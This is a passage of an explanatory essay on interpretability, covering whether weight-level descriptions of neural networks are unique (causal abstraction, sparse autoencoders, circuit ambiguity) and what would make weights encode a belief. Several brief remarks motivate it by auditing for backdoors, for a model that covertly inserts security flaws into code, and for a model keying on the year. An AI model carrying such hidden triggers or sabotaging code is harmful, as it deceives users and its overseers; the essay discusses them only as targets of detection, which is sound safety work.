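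To label the parts, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 passages on which each part was important, along with statistics about the tokens the part responds to and the tokens the decomposed model predicts there. The language model returned a label of about eight words for each part. Typical labels are "first token of the sequence" and "code, markup, and technical formatting". The labels are not always right. For example, the labels for two parts that mainly respond to tokens near the start of a text leave out the role of position.

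Even a perfect label of this kind would describe only when a part is active and what it does to the output, not anything the network represents as true. Suppose researchers found the vector that Braun and colleagues imagined for the knowledge that the sky is blue. Its label might be "active after 'the sky is', makes 'blue' more likely", and they could test this by removing the vector and checking whether the prediction changes. But the same label would also fit a vector in a network that had only learned a common phrase.

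## How do we know a higher-level description is right, and is there only one?

Descriptions of whole computations can be as ambiguous as the labels of single parts, because two different algorithms may both predict everything a network does in a set of experiments. There is a general argument that a trained network has some short description, and a precise test of whether a proposed description matches the network, but neither ensures that only one description will pass the test.

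### Why a short description should exist

Lucius Bushnaq, who later led the work on parameter decomposition, made the general argument in a 2023 debate published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Many networks have more weights than training examples, so they could fit the examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. Yet trained networks often do well on new data. Bushnaq argued from Bayesian statistics that a function fitted this way can do so only if it is simple, meaning it has a description shorter than the data and therefore shorter than the weights.

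Suppose the true relationship is y = x, and measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 1, 2 and 3.6. A cubic curve has four coefficients, so it can pass through all four points exactly, but it predicts 18 at x = 6, where the true value is 6. The best straight line misses the points slightly and predicts about 7. Bushnaq gives a similar example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as the language model GPT-3 has weights, 175 billion. It would amount to a lookup table of its training text and would do terribly on any other text. GPT-3 works on new text, so its weights must contain something more economical than a lookup table.

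Counting weights overstates a network's complexity because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, includes a penalty of k · ln(n) for k parameters and n observations. For the earlier model y = (a + b)x, with two parameters and 1,000 observations, the penalty is 13.8. But all settings on the line a + b = 3 fit equally well, so in singular learning theory the model counts as having one parameter, and the penalty is 6.9.

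Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Bushnaq's opponent in the debate, objected that some of the information in a network may have no short description. Strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, and a chess program could do the same. Bushnaq agreed that networks store some data this way but thought researchers could treat it like the contents of a hard disk, separate it from the rest of the network, and then look for the short algorithm that controls when the network uses it.

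This answer is reasonable for algorithms but leaves out much of what people hope to read from the weights. No rule generates the capitals of the world's countries, so a network that knows them has to store them more or less one by one. The compressibility argument is therefore least helpful for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France".

### Short but unreadable

A short description can also be useless to a human reader. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but doesn't help anyone understand it. The small network that adds numbers modulo 29 has an even shorter description, namely the program that trained it, including the random seed. Running the program again would reproduce every weight, but you would not learn from reading it that the network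 represents numbers as waves.

A short description isn't necessarily readable, so a further assumption is needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided that the system's knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most things". Both forms assume that people have time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

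The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect the network's behaviour but have no workable translation into human terms. An unfamiliar concept is not necessarily alien. Bushnaq's example is the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that had to be discovered but that engineers now learn routinely. Bushnaq expects language models to contain other algorithms that people could learn and then write as ordinary programs.

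Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave the class of complexity undefined, so nobody can test the strong form yet. The weak form may not be enough for an auditor, since people could understand 99 per cent of a model's behaviour and still miss a backdoor in the rest.

### Testing a description by intervention

Causal abstraction is a common way to check a short, readable description of a network. It treats the description as a simpler model and compares how the model and the network respond to interventions. An intervention forces one part of a system into a chosen state and lets the rest run as usual.

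The definition uses two maps. The map τ coarse-grains states of the network N into states of the simpler model A, and the map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention I,

τ(N after I) = A after ω(I)

For a higher-level description to be right, intervening and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining and then intervening. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this idea to describe many interpretability methods in common terms, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

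Take a network that reports whether at least two of three binary inputs are 1:

p = ReLU(x1 + x2), q = ReLU(x3)

y = ReLU(p + q − 1) − ReLU(p + q − 2)

The proposed model computes an intermediate sum, s = x1 + x2, and outputs 1 if s + x3 is at least 2. If this is right, unit p should carry s. We can test this by running the network on (1, 1, 0), replacing p with its value from a run on (0, 0, 1), and then computing the rest of the network as usual.

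| Run | p | q | Network's output | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0), with p from (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap changes the output from 1 to 0, as the model predicts. The eight possible inputs give 64 ordered pairs to test, and the model's predictions are correct for all of them. In larger networks, researchers sample the pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the model predicts.

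A model can match the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly and still fail the test. For example, a rival model might compute t = x2 + x3 first and then add x1, which gives the right answer on all eight inputs. Swapping t from (0, 1, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 0) changes t from 0 to 1, so the rival predicts an output of 1. But both inputs give p = 1 and q = 0, so swapping the hidden states changes nothing and the network still outputs 0. The rival fails because the network has already merged x1 and x2, so t can't be recovered from p and q.

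Both models pass on a slightly different network, and nothing in that network favours one grouping over the other. Its three hidden units copy x1, x2 and x3, and the output uses their total as before. Swapping the first two units together matches the model with s on all 64 pairs, and swapping the last two together matches the model with t on all 64.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates the question of whether the two levels agree from the question of where each of the model's variables is located in the network. Matching results under interventions answer only the first. Constructive causal abstraction is stricter and requires a separate block of the network for each variable. In this example, the model with s meets that requirement, with two units for s and one for x3, but so does the model with t.

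### When a coarse level runs by itself

Causal abstraction tests a model that somebody has already proposed. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studies when a coarse level works as a system in its own right. The standard example is software: when a program sets c to a + b, the result depends on a and b, not on the state of particular electrons in the computer's transistors.

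Suppose a clock has positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each second its hand moves forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. If you record only whether the position is even or odd, the record flips with probability 0.9 from every position, so seeing the hand would not help you predict the record. Rosas and colleagues call this information closure, meaning that you can predict the coarse level's future from the coarse level alone as well as you could with access to the level below.

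Recording only whether the position is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) works less well, because this level is not closed. If the record so far is high, low, low, the chance that the next entry is high is 0.81. Someone who can see the hand can predict the next entry better, because the chance is 0.9 if the hand is at 1 and zero if it is still at 0.

To test for computational closure, Rosas and colleagues compare the machines that generate the behaviour at each level. They build each machine by grouping together all histories that lead to the same predictions. The clock's machine has four states, one for each position, and the even–odd record's machine has two. Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 turns the larger machine into the smaller one, so the even–odd level is computationally closed. The low–high level is not closed, because its machine has to track how long the record has stayed the same, and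 no merging of the four positions produces a machine that does this.

Rosas and colleagues relate computational closure to renormalisation because it lets a theorist obtain the coarse level's theory by simplifying the fine level's theory. They prove that when the coarse state is a function of the current fine state, information closure implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply information closure. They also prove that information closure is equivalent to causal closure, meaning that interventions at the coarse level can make every difference that matters to that level's future.

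Information closure requires that the dropped details add nothing to the predictions, which is stricter than separation of scales, where they can have a small effect on the observables. Several levels can meet this standard. The full clock, the even–odd record and a trivial description that never changes are all closed. In general, the closed levels form a hierarchy of finer and coarser descriptions. These are compatible, like a street map and a map of the whole country. The models with s and t are harder to reconcile, because they give different steps for the same computation.

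### Any algorithm can fit almost any network

One unit carried s in the small network, but a variable in a language model may involve thousands of units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the proposed algorithm's as often as possible.

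This procedure can succeed even when the algorithm has nothing to do with the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these further conditions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
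- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

If every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough map can identify the input from them and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the desired output. The agreement then comes from the map and isn't evidence about how the network works. The rival model didn't fit the two-unit network above because that network breaks the second condition. Most language models probably satisfy it, and Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely do if one ignores rounding.

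The first experiments used small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units each. The inputs are four groups of numbers, and the task is to output whether "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" are both true or both false. With linear alignment maps, algorithms that compute these equalities as intermediate steps matched the first layers much better than the third, which suggests that the network computes them early. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities. The non-linear maps even reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks.

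In the second set of experiments, language models with 31 million to 410 million weights had to supply the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names reappear in the same order or the reverse order, and picks the name to predict accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps achieved 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes, whose weights were still random.

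The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. In the equality task, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent for a third algorithm, which only copies the first group of numbers. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map to only 1,000 examples, its accuracy on them exceeded 99 per cent, so they think their maps were too small to reach that accuracy on the full set of 1.28 million. In practice, some false descriptions are harder to fit than others, but a high score can still reflect the map's capacity more than the network's structure.

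### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ambiguity also has sources other than complex alignment maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) looks for explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

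There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 distinct formulas for XOR that fit within the depth of their network, and tested the network in two ways.

The first search was for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. It found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search started from two of the formulas and looked for places in the network where interventions matched them. It found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

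These explanations involve different gates or put the same gates in different places, so they are not one account at different levels of detail. The differences also don't come from reordering or rescaling the weights, because the weights stayed fixed throughout.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the other. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

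Training on realistic data may not reduce the ambiguity, even though it requires the network to use each unit for more. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were small enough to search. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This network is still far simpler than a language model, but anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears at that scale has to explain why.

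### Features that depend on the dictionary

The search for features has a similar problem. Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a model's true features, a complete list of units that can't be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

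One test of completeness moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, it carried information that dictionary had lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size.

The larger dictionaries have a different flaw in that they can replace simple features with combinations of them. Suppose the true features of a set of images are three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine features, it can have one for each combination, and only one is active at a time. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, which favours the nine combinations even though the six simpler features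 describe the images better.

Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation among the original features, but the pieces it found were often informative. Given a description of them, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time.

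Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two runs as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its read and write directions were both similar enough to those of its match. The runs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features on a model with 160 million weights, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

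Training more dictionaries did not solve the problem. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of a run's features had no match in any other run. The dictionaries were more alike when trained for longer and less alike when they were larger. An older type of sparse autoencoder was more stable than the newer type used in most of the tests.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would be active. The closest feature in the other run responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a basic part of the model, because a second run may produce a different set of features with equally clear labels.

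### Narrowing the choice

One response is to allow only simple alignment maps, usually linear ones. A linear map can rotate activations but can't look up individual inputs, so the theorem no longer applies. In the language-model experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope if they were detecting a real mechanism.

Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear form, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Some variables seem to have a more complicated form, and a linear search could miss them. Linear maps can also give false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to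 control whether the verb is singular or plural.

Another response is to prefer the simplest description. This fits the compressibility argument, but it requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. Simplicity also depends on which operations count as basic. XOR takes one step if it is basic and several if only "and", "or" and "not" are. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether using one more unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation.

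Testing on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the non-linear maps failed on the untrained language model but worked perfectly on the trained one. This is good evidence that the non-linear maps had memorised names in the untrained model and captured something more general in the trained one. Linear maps also did reasonably well on the trained model.

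The choice of new inputs matters, however. The original experiments also used sentences that were absent from the map's training data, but the maps passed because the names in those sentences had appeared in that data. Some networks have no new inputs to try. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, and the tens of thousands of explanations already agree on all of them. Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its answers, but it can't distinguish between two accounts that are both correct about every input.

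Researchers could also make the test stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify leaving anything out. Parameter decomposition similarly requires that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. But there may be no readable description that passes such a strict test. The decomposed language model still failed badly when researchers searched hard for harmful removals.

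The remaining option is to accept several descriptions and choose between them by purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a model really uses. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the same motion in different terms and give the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation always depends on how much precision someone needs and how they measure it, much as a coarse-graining depends on its observables and permitted error.

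If two descriptions correctly predict the effect of every intervention, either may be enough for an engineer who wants to control the network. But having more than one such description weakens any claim about what the network itself represents. In the network with three copying units, "it first adds x1 and x2" and "it first adds x2 and x3" are equally good descriptions, so neither captures a fact about the network that the other misses. An auditor who wants to know whether a model takes the year to be 2024 needs an answer that doesn't depend on the random seed used to train the dictionary.

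## What would make it true that weights encode a proposition?

When we say that a model takes the year to be 2024, we attribute something like a belief to it. If the claim is true, some fact about the model must make it true, but philosophers disagree about what kind of fact. The best-known argument that a neural network could lack beliefs altogether uses a network with only 73 parameters.

### A network that judges sixteen statements

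Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network to judge whether statements such as "Dogs have fur" are true. (Connectionism is the study of the mind through neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.) Each statement enters the network as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The table gives four examples.

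| Statement | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 16 input units feeding four hidden units, which feed one output unit, for a total of 68 connection weights and 5 biases. They trained it on ten true statements and six false ones, stopping when its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

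In one sense, the network has stored the information that dogs have fur. But no part of it is used only for that fact. Eight of the sixteen digits for "Dogs have fur" are 1, so 32 input weights contribute to the answer, along with the four output weights and all five biases. Of these 41 numbers, 33 also contribute to the answer for "Dogs have paws".

An older model of memory, the semantic network, instead gives every proposition its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. You can delete the node for "Dogs have fur" without changing the rest of the network.

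Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, but none of the differences was a separate representation of the added statement.

### What belief is supposed to require

The other half of the argument concerns our ordinary assumption about beliefs, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. It means that beliefs are functionally discrete, that each has a meaning, and that each can help cause other beliefs and actions. Because beliefs are discrete, people can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

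A discrete belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues see no way to ask the same question about Network A, because the numbers that store one statement also store the others.

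The argument therefore has two premises:

- In networks of this kind, no separate part stands for a single proposition and acts independently of the rest.
- A belief has to be a separate part of that kind.

If both are true, such networks have no beliefs. If human memory works like such a network, people have none either, just as there turned out to be no caloric, the fluid scientists once used to explain heat. Ramsey and colleagues defend only this conditional claim and take no position on how human memory works. They also restrict it to networks that spread their information widely, have hidden units with no obvious meaning, and are meant as theories of thought, not of the brain's wiring.

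Ramsey and colleagues considered two other things in a network that might be the belief that dogs have fur. One is the pattern of activations that the statement produces, which in Network A is 21, 75, 73 and 12 across the four hidden units. But a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. The other is the network's disposition to produce that pattern. The disposition lasts, but they argue that the dispositions for different statements are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is idle.

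### Are the parts really inseparable?

The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that have learned the same statements can have very different weights. For example, four hidden units can be arranged in 24 orders without changing what the network computes. A better test is whether someone could add one statement to Network A without disturbing the others.

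In this case somebody could, because the ninth and tenth digits are 0 in all sixteen original statements, so the eight weights from those inputs have no effect on the original answers. If you set the four weights from the ninth input equal to those from the fourteenth, and the four from the tenth input to zero, "Fish have eggs" has exactly the same effect on the hidden units as "Fish have fins", so the network classifies it as true. For the same reason, it classifies "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs" as false.

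This edit passes the test from the Henry's nap example, since it adds a judgement without changing the old ones. But the network treats "eggs" and "fins" identically for every animal, so it may have acquired only a second word for fins, rather than the belief that fish have eggs. The edit also relies on two inputs that the original statements happened not to use, and there are no such inputs for "Dogs have fur".

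Forster and Saidel (1994) attacked the premise about networks more generally in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the units and weights behind one representation are active, every other representation stored in them must be active too, and they built a small network as a counterexample. Egan (1995) writes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that one can add or delete a single representation in Forster and Saidel's network even though the representation is distributed.

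The two-by-two matrix from the discussion of parameter decomposition shows how this can happen. All four of its weights (3, 1, 1 and 3) combine part C, which responds to the sum of the inputs, with part D, which responds to their difference. You can still delete D alone by changing all four weights to 2. The output for (1, 1), which depends only on C, is still (4, 4), while the output for (1, −1) changes from (2, −2) to (0, 0).

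Ramsey replied that no feature of Forster and Saidel's model is truly both discrete and distributed. One could object to the matrix on similar grounds. If you describe its inputs and outputs by their sum and difference, it has only two non-zero weights, 4 for C and 2 for D, so each part is stored in a single weight. But this shows that whether storage counts as distributed can depend on the choice of coordinates. A belief could be a separate part of a network without corresponding to individual weights or units.

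Ramsey and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 1990. They compared it to a word processor, which may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory and can still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that a network might contain a similar hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

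Parameter decomposition is in effect a search for such a code. It has found parts of a language model's weights that matter only on some inputs, which is evidence against the premise about networks. These parts may be discrete, but that does not make them beliefs that something is the case.

### Does a belief have to be a separate part?

Egan accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition but denies that this rules out beliefs, since information spread over many weights can still help cause an answer. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a single cause of the disease, although its complicated chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs might likewise be discrete in psychology but not in a description of the weights. Coarse-graining provides a familiar example, since a gas has a temperature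 even though none of its parts is the temperature.

Ramsey and colleagues had another argument against this kind of reply. Psychologists generalise about everyone who believes that dogs have fur, but the many possible networks that store this information seem to share nothing that can be described in terms of units and weights. Forster and Saidel objected to this argument too, and Ramsey later largely agreed with them and revised the argument.

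The philosopher Daniel Dennett separated beliefs from inner parts more completely. In his view, a system has a belief if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has that belief. How the system works inside is a separate question.

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes in more detail what such a belief would consist of. People who believe that there is beer in the fridge tend to say so when asked, look there when they want one, conclude that the fridge isn't empty, and feel surprised if the beer is gone. To have the belief is to fit enough of this pattern, and no single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Exceptions don't count against the belief if something else explains them, as when a stingy person hides his beer from a thirsty guest. When someone is gradually forgetting a fact, neither "believes it" nor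 "doesn't believe it" may be quite right.

On this account, the weights make it true that a network believes something by determining what the network would do in a wide range of situations. No particular weights have to be the belief. Network A would hardly qualify as believing that dogs have fur, because all it can do with that fact is output a number close to 1. A language model can use the fact in conversation and draw conclusions from it, though it's unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to feeling surprised. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has since proposed a modified notion of belief that avoids the question of consciousness.

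The dispositional view answers the philosophical question, but it doesn't make an auditor's job easier. Auditors care most about the dispositions that no test has triggered yet, and to predict those, they still need to know what in the weights produces them.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject Schwitzgebel's approach. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what that relation is. If they are right, a network would need something more like an internal sentence, not just a suitable pattern of behaviour.

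Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge is a compromise between these views. Its test is whether a single underlying cause explains all the steps that a piece of knowledge would account for. Davies built on Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another might have one inner state for each name and each predicate. Both understand all 100 sentences, but if the second speaker loses the state for one name, they stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it at once.

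This criterion doesn't require internal sentences, and researchers can test it on weights. In Network A, the seventh and eighth inputs are on only for dogs, so the eight weights from them contribute to every judgement about dogs and to none about cats or fish. These weights are a common cause of the judgements about dogs, but not one specific to the proposition that dogs have fur. GPT-2 small seems to fall short in a different way. Its link from Tiger Woods to golf works in only one direction, so no single cause produces everything that the proposition "Tiger Woods plays golf" would explain. Egan lists Davies among the philosophers who thought that connectionism threatened the everyday conception of thinkers, so Davies did not assume that networks would have the right causal structure.

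### Solving for what a system believes

Chalmers disagrees with Ramsey and colleagues about what belief requires. He holds that a network can have propositional attitudes, such as believing and wanting, even if its design is not based on them. His programme, propositional interpretability, aims to work out what those attitudes are.

The programme has a precedent in a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind. The problem of radical interpretation is to work out from the physical facts what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Donald Davidson, who had named the problem a year earlier, allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour.

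Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and he allows relevant facts about its environment. Lewis did not think anyone could carry out his project on a real person. With an AI system, engineers can read every weight and rerun the system under any conditions they like, but they lack a complete theory of which computational facts amount to which attitudes.

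Chalmers proposes testing progress through thought logging, in which a tool lists a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. More ambitious versions would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

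Such a log would be easier to produce for activations than for weights. But if standing beliefs are in the weights, as both Egan and Chalmers suggest, a log based only on activations would leave out the belief that Paris is the capital of France whenever the system wasn't using it.

The standing beliefs also form an endless list. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France seems to believe that either Paris or Rome is, that either Paris or Oslo is, and so on. Suppose a network knows whether each of five unrelated statements is true. You can combine the five with "and", "or" and "not" into about 4.3 billion statements that differ in logical content, and what the network knows is enough to work out which half are true. Egan points out that models that store beliefs as sentences have the same problem, because they don't have room to store every standing belief as a sentence.

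Chalmers suggests that a log could cover only active attitudes, only the most significant ones, or only those that match a search. But two networks with the same list of beliefs can arrive at them differently. Suppose one network stores the answer to "Is either Paris or Rome the capital of France?" separately, while another looks up the capital and then applies a general procedure for "or". Both would have the same belief in the log, but if someone edited the fact about Paris, only the second network would change its answer. A useful log would therefore need a cutoff based on how much computation separates a stored fact from a given belief.

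There might also be more than one correct log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the old problem, from the work of Quine and Davidson, that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence equally well. For example, suppose a system will give up at most 8 units of some resource to prevent a failure. It might expect a loss of 10 units with probability 0.8, or a loss of 20 with probability 0.4. Evidence from inside the system could help decide between these, but as with the competing algorithms in the previous section, it isn't guaranteed to leave only one possibility.

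### Information and use

Any theory that links weights to propositions has to explain why a state of a network means one thing and not another. Chalmers identifies two criteria that most current theories rely on. According to the information criterion, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, so a unit that is active mainly when a picture contains a cat represents cats. According to the use criterion, what a state represents depends on its effects, so if boosting a unit makes a model talk about cats, that is evidence that the unit represents cats. The information criterion works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use criterion handles these better but often leaves several interpretations open, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

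Researchers can apply both criteria to activations. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a particular square held a black tile. This is information about a whole proposition, not just a concept. When the researchers changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile, which is evidence that it used the information.

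The information criterion is much harder to apply to weights. A trained weight is the same for every input, so it can't correlate with anything in the input. To find a correlation, you would have to vary the training. For example, you could train 100 networks on ordinary texts and 100 on texts in which Lyon is the capital of France, and look for weights that differ consistently between the groups. This would be expensive for a language model. You also might not know which weights to compare, because networks trained from different random starts can use different units for the same job. Some theories define information by the correlations that held while a system was learning or evolving. These theories suit weights better, because training shaped the weights, but applying them requires a detailed record of the training.

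Testing use is also harder, because changing an activation affects one run of the network, while changing a weight affects every run that uses the weight. If you change the first weight of the two-by-two matrix from 3 to 2, the output for (1, 1) changes from (4, 4) to (3, 4), and the output for (1, −1) changes from (2, −2) to (1, −2). The change damages both parts, so it doesn't show what either one is used for. To delete D alone, you have to change all four weights together, which requires already knowing how the matrix divides into parts.

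### What the weights leave out

The weights alone may not determine which proposition a network has stored. Nothing in Network A connects the digits 11000011 with dogs. If Ramsey and colleagues had used the same codes and the same pattern of true and false for three kinds of vehicle and their parts, the same training run would have produced the same 73 numbers. The weights would then have stored information about vehicles.

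Philosophers call the general view externalism. It became widely accepted after Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its oceans is a different substance, XYZ. People on Earth who think "there is water in the ocean" have a belief about H2O, while their doubles on Twin Earth have one about XYZ, even though they are alike inside. Similarly, two language models could have identical weights and different beliefs if one learned from texts written on Earth and the other from texts written on Twin Earth.

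Chalmers offers several ways to deal with this. An interpreter could include facts about the environment, although it may be hard to say in advance which ones are needed. Alternatively, the interpreter could look only for narrow content, the part of a belief's content that depends only on the system's internal states. A description such as "the clear liquid around here" can often stand in for "water" without much loss. An auditor could usually accept this, since a model that inserts security flaws into "the program I've been asked to write" is dangerous whatever the program is. But a method that looks only at weights can therefore recover at most part of a proposition's content.

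An interpreter must also work out how the concepts in a proposition fit together. "Greg lives in Italy and Ann lives in Japan" contains the same concepts as "Greg lives in Japan and Ann lives in Italy". Chalmers discusses a method by Feng and colleagues that recovers this structure from activations. One classifier finds names, another finds countries, and a third checks which name and country belong together by using the fact that the activations for a matching pair share values in a particular set of directions. The method produces a list of simple propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers finds this suggestive but notes that the method is far from open-ended.

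Weights can record pairings too. Suppose a matrix's input is (1, 0) for Greg and (0, 1) for Ann, and its output (1, 0) stands for Italy and (0, 1) for Japan. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) links Greg to Italy and Ann to Japan, while one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) links Greg to Japan and Ann to Italy. But the matrix does not specify the relation. The same numbers could represent "lives in", "was born in" or "has never visited", depending on what the rest of the network does with the output. They also don't show whether the network treats the pairing as a fact or as part of a story.

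### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a way to judge whether something inside a language model counts as a belief. They start from the difficulty of judging this by behaviour alone. You can find out which of two statements a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one to bet on, with a dollar as the prize if it is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a mechanism that marks statements as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

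Their four standards are matters of degree. The last column of the table gives an example of how a candidate could fail each one.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
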